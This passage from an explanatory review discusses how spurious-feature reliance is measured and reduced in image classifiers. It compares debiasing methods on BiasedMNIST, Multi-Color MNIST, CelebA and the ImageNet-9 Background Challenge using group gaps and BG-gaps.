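According to the WACV paper, a high gap indicates that a method relies heavily on spurious patterns that favour the majority group. Bahng and colleagues use similar reasoning in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. They measured accuracy for every pair of background colour and digit, and interpreted higher accuracy on the matching pairs as heavy reliance on colour. When colour matched class in 99.7% of training images, their standard network scored 100% on biased test data and 33.4% on unbiased data. If the biased score is taken as majority accuracy, and a tenth of the unbiased images have matching colours, accuracy on the remaining images is about 26% and the gap is about 74 points.

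The gap can also be strongly negative, and a large gap indicates reliance whatever its sign. LearnedMixin, a debiasing method that combines a network's outputs with those of a deliberately biased one, scored 6.7% on the biased data and 50.2% on the unbiased data, a gap of −43.5 points. The network did worse when the colour matched, so by the same reasoning colour still strongly influenced it.

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) uses a statistical test for this gap in text classifiers. Among texts containing a word that usually accompanies one label, the test compares accuracy on those with that label to accuracy on those with another label. If the model has not learned the association, the two accuracies should be equal, so the test checks whether accuracy is higher on texts with the usual label.

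The gap between majority and minority groups is informative only if the split into groups makes sense. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) points out that dividing images into those that follow a correlation and those that break it is accurate only if the spurious feature in every image has a value associated with some class. BiasedMNIST meets this condition by design, because each colour is paired with a digit. Photographs may have scenery that isn't associated with any class, and such images neither follow the correlation nor break it.

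The two groups must also be equally difficult apart from the match. BiasedMNIST largely meets this condition. If the classes are balanced, every digit and every colour makes up a tenth of both groups, so a digit that is hard to recognise or a colour that is hard to see should lower both accuracies about equally. Independent draws balance the other bias variables too. The remaining assumption is that the paired combinations are not easier to recognise for some reason unrelated to training, as they might be if the digits that are hardest to read when small had been paired with large sizes.

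The group gap reveals a feature's influence only if that influence produces a difference in accuracy between the groups. A feature can alter a network's scores without changing its answer, which is why Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare the score for the predicted class with and without a cue in the same image. The group gap counts only right and wrong answers, and it compares different images. It can therefore also miss a feature's influence when the changes the feature causes cancel out within a group, as they did in the earlier example of recoloured images.

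Comparing gaps also assumes that a point of gap represents the same amount of reliance for every variable and every network. Without this assumption, the ECCV figures can show that digit size is associated with a larger loss of accuracy in ResNet-18 than letters are, but not that the network relies on size about five times as much as on letters.

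## What happens when the strength, number and kind of planted biases are varied?

In the WACV paper, Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven debiasing methods on the 3×3 version of BiasedMNIST, with p_bias set to 0.7 for all seven variables. They also ran all eight on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Five of the debiasing methods need labels for the bias variables they are meant to correct.

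| Procedure | Needs bias labels | What it does | Unbiased accuracy, BiasedMNIST | Unbiased accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | Minimises average error | 42.0% | 80.3% |
| Group upweighting | yes | Divides each image's loss by the size of its group | 30.1% | 87.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | Concentrates on the group with the highest loss | 27.2% | 88.5% |
| RUBi | yes | Gives more weight to images whose class the bias labels alone don't predict | 38.9% | 87.2% |
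| Learning Not to Learn | yes | Penalises internal features that reveal the bias variable | 40.6% | 79.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | Looks for features that support the same classifier in every group | 38.7% | 79.8% |
| Learning from Failure | no | Trains one network to exaggerate easy cues and a second on the images the first finds hard | 56.6% | 77.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | Penalises extreme outputs, which leaves more room for weaker features | 41.3% | 88.6% |

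All eight procedures used a small four-layer convolutional network on BiasedMNIST and ResNet-18 on CelebA. Shrestha's group chose the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and each method's own settings based on unbiased accuracy on validation images. The BiasedMNIST figures are averages of three runs, but the CelebA figures come from single runs, so the 0.1-point difference between spectral decoupling and Group DRO on CelebA is not meaningful.

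Group DRO beat standard training by 8.2 points on CelebA but scored 14.8 points lower than it on BiasedMNIST. Learning from Failure had the lowest score on CelebA and the highest on BiasedMNIST. On CelebA, the labels covered the only spurious feature studied, and there were only four groups. On BiasedMNIST, the label-based methods used labels for one variable at a time, and the table gives the average over the seven variables.

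Individual results vary widely around these averages. RUBi scored 49.5% with labels for the colour of the distracting shapes and 24.0% with labels for digit colour. Shrestha and colleagues write that all the label-based methods did worse than standard training, but six of the 35 combinations of method and labelled variable in their appendix scored above 42.0%, four of them with RUBi.

### One labelled variable and six hidden ones

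The gaps below, in percentage points, come from the accuracies in the same appendix. In every row except the first, the method had labels for background colour only.

| Procedure | Overall accuracy | Gap, background colour (labelled) | Gap, digit colour | Gap, distracting shape | Gap, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.0% | 31.2 | 35.9 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Group upweighting | 39.0% | 3.1 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 31.7 |
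| Group DRO | 32.8% | 21.4 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| RUBi | 47.9% | 4.2 | 34.2 | 32.6 | 31.7 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 44.0% | 12.3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 38.0% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 29.4 |

Group upweighting and RUBi almost removed the gap for background colour but left the others about as large as before, or slightly larger. The same happened when the labels were for other variables. Group upweighting never left a gap of more than 4.4 points for the labelled variable, while Group DRO left gaps of 16 to 26 points for every labelled variable except position. The hidden variables still predicted the digit 70% of the time, so a network that could no longer gain from background colour could use them instead.

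Learning Not to Learn roughly halved all the gaps, including those for variables it had no labels for, but overall accuracy rose by only two points. For background colour, minority accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.5%, while majority accuracy fell from 70.3% to 55.8%. Most of the reduction in the gap came from more mistakes on images whose background matched the digit. Learning from Failure did better without labels for any of the variables. It reduced the gap for every variable except position and raised minority accuracy from about 39% to about 55%.

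### Digit position and the choice of network

The gaps for digit position were small, between 2.2 and 8.7 points depending on the method, although p_bias was the same as for the other variables. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their convolutional network could not use position. Such a network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it detects a shape without directly recording where the shape is. To test this, they added CoordConv layers, which supply each pixel's coordinates as extra input, and the gaps for position rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

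The data hadn't changed, so the larger gaps must come from the network. A small gap in one architecture therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in another. The result also shows how much the kind of cue matters, apart from how well it predicts the label.

In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) later examined where a network encodes each kind of cue. They trained ResNet-18 on the 5×5 version of BiasedMNIST, froze it, and trained probes on the output of each of its four blocks of layers. Texture was easiest to decode after the first block, position and digit size after the last, and the remaining variables after the third. After the last block, every bias variable except texture colour was easier to decode than the digit. This includes the letters, even though ResNet-18 had a fairly small group gap for them in the ECCV experiments. How easily a cue can be decoded is therefore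 again a poor guide to how much it affects accuracy.

### From one labelled variable to seven

To test whether methods fail on BiasedMNIST simply because they have labels for too few variables, Shrestha's group kept all seven planted correlations and increased the number of labelled variables from one to seven. They labelled the distracting shape first, then added texture, digit colour, background colour, texture colour, shape colour and position. Standard training, which uses no labels, stayed at 42.0%, and Learning from Failure stayed at 56.6%.

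| Labelled variables | Group upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi | Learning Not to Learn | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 25.2% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 17.4% | 27.9% | 10.0% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| 4 | 30.1% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 21.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 28.4% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 24.8% |
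| 7 | 44.0% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 21.8% |

Giving the methods labels for more variables mostly lowered their accuracy. Learning Not to Learn fell to chance accuracy as soon as it had a second variable to remove, and RUBi did by the third or fourth. Group upweighting recovered and ended slightly above standard training, although Shrestha and colleagues write that every label-based method stayed below it.

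The recovery probably happened because the method became close to standard training on slightly less biased data, not because the extra labels helped. Suppose there are 50,000 training images and the variables are drawn independently. With three labelled variables, the images that break all three pairings make up 2.7% of the training set but receive nearly a third of the total weight, so a small number of images dominates training. With all seven labelled, most occupied groups contain a single image, and most images that break at least two pairings have similar weights. Each variable then matches the digit in about 59% of cases after weighting, compared with 70% before. The gaps fit this explanation. With all seven variables labelled, the gap was 29.1 points for background colour and 29.8 for texture, almost the same as with standard training.

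RUBi's score of about 10% has a different cause. With labels for five variables, the network classified images almost entirely by the colour of the distracting shapes, one of the two variables without labels, rather than guessing at random. Its majority accuracy for this colour was 88.2% and its minority accuracy was 1.2%.

Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation probably had trouble partly because both depend on comparing groups, and there were so many groups that most were empty or tiny. The tuning may also have contributed. Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings for BiasedMNIST in a single run with labels for the distracting shape only, and a penalty that suits one variable may be far too strong for seven. Some of these methods might do better if retuned for each number of labelled variables.

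The same study also tested Group DRO on GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs. When the answers formed two groups, it scored 46.9%, slightly above the 44.8% of standard training. It scored 19.4% with 133,328 groups but only 10.8% with 115, so the number of groups can't fully explain these scores.

Li, Vo and Nakayama varied the number of planted correlations rather than the number of labels. They built seven datasets in the 5×5 format, starting with digit colour and adding size, position, texture, texture colour, letter and letter colour in turn. With digit colour alone, every method scored highly. They attribute this to the digit covering only a small part of the image, which makes its colour hard to learn. Most methods lost accuracy quickly once digit size was added, while their own method, Partition-and-Debias, stayed accurate until the fourth variable. The order was fixed, so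 the experiment can't separate the effect of having more variables from the effect of adding a particular one.

### Stronger correlations

In the WACV experiments, every procedure lost unbiased accuracy as p_bias rose from 0.5 to 0.9. In the ECCV paper, Shrestha and colleagues trained separate networks on the 5×5 version at p_bias values of 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The methods scored about the same at 0.75, but their scores differed more at higher values. OccamResNet, their own network, scored about 98% in a single run at 0.5 and about 63% at 0.95. In Partition-and-Debias, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet scored 94.5% at 0.75 and 53.9% at 0.95.

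Raising p_bias leaves fewer training images that contradict several cues at once, which helps explain the drop. If the six variables are independent, about 8,500 of the 50,000 training images contradict at least three cues when p_bias is 0.75, but only about 110 do when it is 0.95. At 0.95, a network can therefore classify nearly every training image correctly by following most of the planted cues, and learning the digit's shape would improve its training accuracy very little.

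The same p_bias can be harder to handle in one dataset than in another. The small network in the WACV paper scored 42.0% at 0.7, far below the 94.5% of the ImageNet-trained network at 0.75. The two experiments differ in the network, the images and the bias variables, and nobody has varied these one at a time. A much stronger correlation can do less damage when colour is the only planted bias, as in the dataset called BiasedMNIST. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), a network with standard training scored 88.9% on that dataset when colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, and 66.1% at 99.7%.

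### Two colours of unequal strength

Images in Multi-Color MNIST have separate left and right background colours. Li and colleagues matched the right colour to the digit in 95% of training images and varied the left colour's match rate from 95% to 99.5%. The table shows accuracy on test images where only one colour matched the digit, and on those where neither did.

| Strength of left colour | Procedure | Only left matches | Only right matches | Neither matches |
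|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | Standard training | 98.7% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 99.5% | Learning from Failure | 7.6% | 96.5% | 5.9% |
| 99% | Standard training | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% |
| 99% | Learning from Failure | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| 98% | Standard training | 96.6% | 64.4% | 12.4% |
| 98% | Learning from Failure | 9.7% | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| 95% | Standard training | 91.1% | 87.0% | 26.0% |
| 95% | Learning from Failure | 71.1% | 69.8% | 39.6% |

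With standard training, the network relied mostly on the stronger colour cue. When the left colour matched the class in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%, accuracy was 97.1% on images where only the left colour matched and 27.5% where only the right did. Since both cues are colours, this is good evidence that strength affects which cue a network uses.

Learning from Failure shifted reliance from the left colour to the right. Its first network, meant to exaggerate easy cues, identified images with a mismatched left colour almost perfectly, but identified those with a mismatched right colour no better than chance. The second network therefore concentrated on images where the left colour was misleading. The right colour still matched the digit in 95% of those images, so the second network learned to use it. When neither colour matched, the method did about as well as standard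 training at left-colour strengths of 98% and 99%, and slightly better at 99.5%.

When both colours had a strength of 95%, the first network found different colours in different runs. Accuracy on images where only the left colour matched had a standard deviation of 33.7 points over three runs, so the averages in the last row don't describe a typical network.

Li and colleagues argue that Learning from Failure did well in the WACV study because all seven variables there had the same strength. Equal strength can't be enough, because the method was unstable with two equal colours. It also did poorly in later tests on the 5×5 version, where the variables again had equal strength. There it scored 35.2% at a p_bias of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 9.8. Its advantage in the WACV study may depend on the moderate p_bias of 0.7, which left many images that contradict each cue. *Towards Real-world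 Debiasing* reports that the method's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose as the correlation grew stronger, then fell when the correlation became extreme.

Li and colleagues' own method, DebiAN, alternates between training two networks. One divides the images of each class into two groups so that the classifier's confidence differs between them as much as possible. The other, the classifier itself, then gives more weight to the group on which it is less confident. At strengths of 99% and 95%, DebiAN scored 76.5% when only the colour on the right matched and 16.0% when neither colour did, compared with 27.5% and 5.2% for standard training. It still misclassified most images in which neither colour matched.

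### Tuning on a different mix of groups

The best choice among several trained versions of a model depends on how much each group counts. Shrestha and colleagues varied this with Acc(α), the formula from the previous section that weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data raised to the power α. In CelebA, men without blond hair are about 50 times as common as blond men, so their accuracy counts 50 times as much at α = 1, about seven times as much at 0.5 and 2,500 times as much at 2. The two groups count equally at 0, and blond men count 50 times as much at −1.

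For each method, Shrestha's group trained nine models with different learning rates and weight decays. For each of seven values of α from −1 to 2, they selected the model with the highest Acc(α) on the validation images and measured its test accuracy. On CelebA, the choice of α strongly affected accuracy on blond men. Accuracy varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, the label-based methods that had improved on standard training. Learning Not to Learn and invariant risk minimisation varied least but brought no improvement. A developer who selects models on data that resemble the training set could therefore lose much of the benefit these methods show in published comparisons.

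Learning from Failure was sensitive to a setting that controls how far its first network exaggerates easy cues. With the original paper's value of 0.7, it scored 86% on the rarest CelebA group but did badly on the others. Its unbiased accuracy on CelebA was highest at 0.1, while the best value on BiasedMNIST was 0.5.

On BiasedMNIST, the wrong learning rate or weight decay reduced accuracy on both majority and minority groups. The same pair of values worked best for nearly all the methods, so the choice of α probably matters less there. Group upweighting and Group DRO usually need a low learning rate and a high weight decay to do well on rare groups, but that combination did not help them on BiasedMNIST. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that several spurious cues give a network many ways to predict the class, and that the most accurate settings are those that let it exploit these cues.

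### OccamNets

The result for digit position suggested that a change of architecture might work where changes to the training procedure had failed. In the ECCV paper, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan designed OccamNets to use no more layers, and no more of the image, than each example requires. The version based on ResNet-18, OccamResNet, works as follows:

1. Each of the network's four blocks has its own *exit*, a small classifier that can give an answer without the later blocks. The exit computes a *class activation map*, a grid with a score for every class at every location, and averages it to get a prediction.
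2. A penalty suppresses parts of the map during training. Wherever the correct class scores below its average for the map, the penalty pushes the scores of all classes towards equality, so that only some locations provide evidence.
3. The first exit gives more weight to images it already finds easy, which exaggerates its reliance on easy cues. It takes no part in testing. Each later exit gives more weight to images that the exit before it found difficult.
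4. A gate at each exit learns to predict whether that exit's answer is right. The gate stops learning once the exit reaches a set accuracy on the training images. Otherwise, a network that fitted all of them would teach the gate to let every image out.
5. At test time, an image leaves at the first of the three remaining exits whose gate gives a score of at least 0.5. If none does, the last exit provides the answer.

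OccamResNet scored 65.0% on the 5×5 version without using any bias labels, compared with 36.8% for ResNet-18. OccamResNet is smaller, with 8 million parameters to ResNet-18's 12 million, but its size doesn't explain the gain, because a wider OccamResNet with 12 million parameters scored 65.9%. Similar changes raised EfficientNet-B2's accuracy from 34.4% to 59.2% and MobileNet-v3's from 40.4% to 49.9%.

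Shrestha and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OccamResNet | 65.0% |
| With a single exit at the end | 35.9% |
| Without suppression of the maps | 48.2% |
| With equal weights for all images | 66.3% |

The extra exits and the suppression both matter a great deal, while weighting difficult images brought no benefit on this dataset. The exits seem to help by changing how the network trains, rather than by letting images leave early. About 60% of test images left at the first of the three exits, but sending every image to the last exit would have given 65.5% accuracy, slightly better than letting images leave early. In another run, a different gate setting cut the share leaving at the first exit to 8.8%, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The experiments therefore support training classifiers at several depths, but give little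 support to the idea that using fewer layers for easy images makes the answers more robust.

On ResNet-18, the methods that had labels for all the bias variables scored lower than OccamResNet did without them. Group upweighting scored 37.7%, PGI 48.6% and Group DRO only 19.2%. Group DRO's score stayed low even with lower learning rates and stronger weight decay. On OccamResNet, Group DRO scored 29.8%, less than half of what the network achieved alone, while PGI reached 69.6%, the highest score in the paper.

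### Later scores on the 5×5 version

The closest later comparison to these 2022 results is in *Partition-and-Debias*, which tested several methods on the 5×5 version at a p_bias of 0.95 and counted position as a seventh bias variable.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Partition-and-Debias | 70.4% |
| OccamNet | 66.9% |
| UBNet | 54.3% |
| ResNet-18, first trained on ImageNet | 53.9% |
| DebiAN | 46.5% |
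| DFA | 44.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 35.2% |

UBNet and DFA are two other debiasing methods that need no bias labels. OccamNet's score is close to the original 65.0%, which suggests that the two papers' datasets are similar enough to compare. The ResNet-18 baselines are not comparable, because Li, Vo and Nakayama used one pretrained on ImageNet. When they trained ResNet-18 from scratch, it scored 33.7%, near the 36.8% in the ECCV paper. Three of the debiasing methods were less accurate than the pretrained baseline.

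Partition-and-Debias has classifiers at four depths, like OccamResNet, but combines their predictions instead of choosing one. Without its other debiasing measures, it still scored 67.5%. With all four classifiers attached to the last block, it scored 52.1%. The classifier at the third block scored 70.7% alone, slightly more than the combination. Both methods thus got most of their improvement from training classifiers at several depths, and in both, a single classifier would have done as well at test time.

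The 70.4% is also less than a point above what OccamResNet had reached with PGI, though PGI needs bias labels and Partition-and-Debias does not. More recent BiasedMNIST scores are often for the single-colour dataset. The method in *Bias In, Bias Out?* searches a trained network for a smaller subnetwork that relies less on the spurious feature, and it scored between 90.4% and 95.8% on that dataset. Those scores don't measure how it would perform with six or seven planted cues.

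## How does the Background Challenge separate the object from its background, and how do models score?

A program can change the background of a BiasedMNIST image without altering the digit, but an experimenter must first cut the object out of a photograph. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this for thousands of ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal*. They called the resulting dataset ImageNet-9 and released its test images with a public challenge, the Background Challenge. That name now often refers to the test images themselves.

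ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 narrow classes, many of them single dog breeds. Xiao's group merged 370 of these into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because they needed photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator has drawn around the object, and the narrow classes had too few. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for totals of 45,405 and 4,050. Another training set, ImageNet-9L, also includes photographs without bounding boxes and is about four times as big.

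### Cutting out objects and filling the holes

Some versions of ImageNet-9 remove everything inside the object's bounding box. For the others, Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that cuts an object out along its outline.

| Version | Object | Background | Cut along |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | unchanged | unchanged | not cut |
| ONLY-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | bounding box |
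| ONLY-BG-T | covered with tiled background | unchanged | bounding box |
| NO-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | outline |
| ONLY-FG | unchanged | black | outline |
| MIXED-SAME | unchanged | from a random image of the same class | outline |
| MIXED-RAND | unchanged | from a random image of a random class | outline |
| MIXED-NEXT | unchanged | from a random image of the next class in a fixed order | outline |

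A composite for one of the three mixed versions needs two photographs:

1. Cut the object out of the first photograph along its outline.
2. In the second photograph, remove everything inside the object's bounding box.
3. Find the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the second photograph that lies outside the box, and repeat it until it covers a whole image.
4. Fill the hole with the matching part of this tiled image. The result is an ONLY-BG-T image.
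5. Paste the first object onto it.

Xiao and colleagues used tiling rather than neural networks, which fill holes more realistically, because the networks may have learned the correlations under study. For example, a network repairing an image of a flower might fill the hole with an insect.

Every photograph in the edited versions has exactly one bounding box. For the background-only versions, the box may cover no more than 90% of the image, so that enough background is left. Xiao's group also checked the test images by hand, but not the training images. They removed images with bad outlines, cut-outs that kept much of their old background, and background images that still showed another member of the class.

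### Why the BG-gap compares two edited sets

The *BG-gap* is accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus accuracy on MIXED-RAND. In both versions, pasted objects have rough edges, and some carry small traces of their old background. The effects of these flaws should largely cancel out in the subtraction. Comparing MIXED-RAND with the original photographs would instead combine the effects of editing with the effect of the background's class.

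A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9L scored 96.3% on the original images, 89.9% on MIXED-SAME and 75.6% on MIXED-RAND. Accuracy therefore fell 6.4 points when the new background came from the right class, and a further 14.3 points, the BG-gap, on MIXED-RAND. Rough edges may not explain all of the 6.4-point drop, because a background from the right class can still suit the object badly, such as a forest behind a seabird.

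The BG-gap is closely related to the group gap in BiasedMNIST. MIXED-SAME corresponds to the majority group, and MIXED-RAND to the unbiased test set. If the randomly chosen background class can be the same as the object's, about one in nine MIXED-RAND backgrounds matches by chance. By the earlier formula, (maj − Acc) / (1 − s), a BG-gap of 14.3 points then corresponds to a group gap of 14.3 / (8/9), or 16.1 points.

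However, the two mixed versions contain the same objects, whereas the majority and minority groups in BiasedMNIST contain different digits. The BG-gap therefore can't come from one set of objects being harder to recognise. Like the group gap, it still misses changes in predictions that cancel out, which a paired swap of backgrounds would count.

Even after an object is removed, the black or tiled rectangle left in its place can show how large it was, and size is correlated with class. To estimate this effect, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ONLY-FG, where objects appear on black, and tested it on images without objects. It scored 23.6% on ONLY-BG-B and 22.6% on ONLY-BG-T, where chance is 11.1%. A network trained on MIXED-RAND scored only about 15% on both, perhaps because size is harder to judge against a varied background. Accuracy on background-only images may therefore partly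 reflect the size of the missing object as well as the scenery.

### What networks learned from each version

Xiao's group trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested each network on all the versions. The table gives accuracies for seven training sets, including the full ImageNet. The BG-gap is the difference in accuracy between the two mixed columns.

| Trained on | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | BG-gap | ONLY-BG-T |
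|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |
| Full ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| MIXED-SAME | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 | 41.6% |
| MIXED-RAND | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 | 14.6% |
| ONLY-FG | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 11.8 | 22.6% |
| ONLY-BG-T | 49.1% | 45.8% | 17.1% | 28.7 | 50.3% |

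Backgrounds predict the class fairly well. The three networks trained without visible objects, one each on ONLY-BG-B, ONLY-BG-T and NO-FG, correctly classified between 42% and 49% of the original photographs. The NO-FG network scored 70.9% on new NO-FG images, but those images show the object's silhouette, so that score partly reflects shape.

The BG-gap shows that these networks, trained on whole photographs, used the background, although they could in principle have ignored it. The gap ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points across five architectures trained on ImageNet-9L, and from 6.0 to 13.6 points across five trained on the full ImageNet. In both cases, the least accurate architecture had the largest gap.

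The network trained on ORIGINAL had a BG-gap of 20.2 points, which is considerable given that a BG-gap in ImageNet-9 can't easily come near 100. Even the network trained on ONLY-BG-T, whose training images contained no objects, had a gap of only 28.7 points, because a background often fails to identify the class.

The network trained on ONLY-FG, which shows objects on black, still had a BG-gap of 11.8 points. Some of its training images may have kept pieces of background, since nobody checked the training outlines by hand. The network might also have inferred the size of the removed object from the tiled areas in the mixed images. Since a BG-gap of this size can arise without training on whole scenes, it doesn't by itself prove that a network learned to associate scenery with classes from its training photographs.

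ResNet-50 had a much smaller gap after training on the full ImageNet than after training on ImageNet-9L, and Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that narrow classes force a network to rely on the object, because two dog breeds may both be photographed on lawns. They built a training set with 16 narrow classes for each of the nine broad ones and compared networks trained on all 144 narrow classes with networks trained on coarser groupings. Training on the 144 classes gave a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points less than training on the nine broad ones.

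Changing the amount of data, the other possible explanation, barely affected the gap, even with training sets ranging from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to small pixel changes designed to cause errors, didn't help either. The advantage of training on the full ImageNet remains unexplained.

Part of the difference on background-only images may arise because a network trained on the full ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, 630 of which lie outside ImageNet-9. If answers outside ImageNet-9 count as errors, random guessing would score less than 11.1%, and a network that correctly identified a lake would be marked wrong. The full-ImageNet network's 17.8% on ONLY-BG-T is therefore hard to compare with the 43.6% of a network that can choose only among the nine classes.

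### The cost of training on random backgrounds

Training on MIXED-RAND removed the BG-gap. The network trained on MIXED-RAND scored 18.0 points higher than the one trained on ORIGINAL when tested on MIXED-RAND, and 22.3 points higher on MIXED-NEXT, where the background always belongs to a wrong class. Its accuracy varied by only 3.8 points across the five test versions that show the right object.

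Training on composites with no link between background and class lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this loss of nearly 13 points seems to come from training on composites, because the network trained on MIXED-SAME, where objects were also pasted but onto backgrounds that matched their class, scored only 75.0% on the same photographs. Breaking the link between background and class accounts for about 1.8 points.

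The network trained on the larger ImageNet-9L dataset also scored higher on MIXED-RAND (75.6%) than the network trained on MIXED-RAND itself (71.5%). It recognised objects well enough to do this despite depending far more on the background's class. Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar settings would want to know its accuracy on MIXED-RAND as well as its BG-gap.

### Worst-case backgrounds and images that need their background

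The BG-gap is an average over randomly chosen backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background caused the network to predict the background's class instead of the object's. Some backgrounds had this effect on many objects. The most effective insect background caused ResNet-50 to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, and 66.6% were misclassified this way with at least one insect background.

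The worst-case figure of 87.5% depends on how many backgrounds the search can try. If it used the test images of the other eight classes, it tried 3,600 backgrounds per object, and only one had to fool the classifier. With one random background per object, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9L misclassified 24.4% of the images. The worst-case figure matters most where someone can choose the scene to deceive the classifier, or where a system sees the same object in very many scenes.

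Xiao's group also asked which ordinary photographs a network could classify only with help from the background. They compared the network's answers on each original image with its answers on the MIXED-RAND and ONLY-BG-T versions. They counted a photograph as needing its background if the network was right on the original but wrong on MIXED-RAND. If the network was also right on ONLY-BG-T, the background alone was enough. Otherwise, the network needed both background and object. The network trained on ORIGINAL needed the background for about 35% of the test images. In another 3%, the original background misled the network, which classified the object correctly once the background was random.

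This method probably overstates how often the network needs the background. It uses MIXED-RAND to test the object alone, but those images also contain a new background, which may mislead the network, and marks from cutting and pasting. The same network scored 12.2 points lower on MIXED-SAME than on ORIGINAL, even though the backgrounds in MIXED-SAME come from the correct class. So for some of the photographs in the 35%, the object alone might have been enough if the editing had been flawless.

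### More accurate networks

Models that were more accurate on ImageNet generally scored higher on every version of ImageNet-9, including ONLY-BG-T, so they were better at classifying backgrounds. They were also less easily misled by backgrounds, as the gap between MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND tended to shrink as ImageNet accuracy increased. Accuracy on ONLY-BG-T rose more slowly than accuracy on the mixed versions.

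The two findings are compatible, because accuracy on ONLY-BG-T measures only how a network behaves when the image contains no object that conflicts with the background. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models can be robust to background changes without losing accuracy on standard benchmarks.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

For *VB-Mitigator* (2025), Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 with seven debiasing methods that need no bias labels, and averaged the accuracies over five runs.

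| Method | ORIGINAL | ONLY-FG | MIXED-RAND | MIXED-NEXT | ONLY-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVias | 96.9% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 32.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 98.2% | 93.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 40.8% |
| FLAC-B | 97.9% | 92.7% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 40.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 97.7% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 36.6% |
| DebiAN | 97.9% | 93.1% | 85.6% | 83.0% | 45.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 94.3% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
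| SoftCon | 47.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% | 28.2% | 24.1% |

MAVias uses other AI models to describe what each image contains, then trains the network to rely less on whatever is irrelevant to the class. It had the highest accuracy on both mixed versions. Every method except SoftCon beat the 75.6% that ResNet-50 scored on MIXED-RAND in 2020 after standard training on ImageNet-9L. But the training settings were different, and the comparison doesn't include a network with standard training under the new settings, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from debiasing.

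It also leaves out MIXED-SAME, so the BG-gap cannot be calculated. Accuracy drops from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND by 7.3 points for MAVias and 9.2 for spectral decoupling, but those drops include the effects of editing the images.

Sarridis and colleagues treat a lower score on ONLY-BG-T as better, but a lower score doesn't always mean a better model. SoftCon had the lowest score only because its training failed and it could hardly classify anything. DebiAN and Learning from Failure were about equally accurate on backgrounds alone, yet DebiAN scored 4.2 points higher on MIXED-RAND.

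*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training an image encoder on captioned images, and its results can be used to calculate a BG-gap. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use. InfoNCE, the objective CLIP uses, trains the encoder to pick the right caption from many. SigLIP trains it to judge whether each image and caption match. LeVLJEPA, the group's own method, predicts the caption's features from the image's and vice versa, without using mismatched pairs. The three encoders have the same architecture and were trained on the same pool of about 92 million captioned images.

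| Training objective | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | BG-gap | ORIGINAL minus MIXED-RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 | 18.67 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 | 18.09 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 | 17.21 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to changes of background, because its accuracy fell least from the originals. Its advantage in the last column comes from losing less accuracy on MIXED-SAME, where the background's class hasn't changed, so it may partly reflect better tolerance of pasted images. SigLIP's BG-gap is 0.2 points smaller than LeVLJEPA's, but this difference means little because, with 4,050 test images, each accuracy on the mixed versions has a standard error of roughly half a point. LeVLJEPA has the highest accuracy on all three versions.

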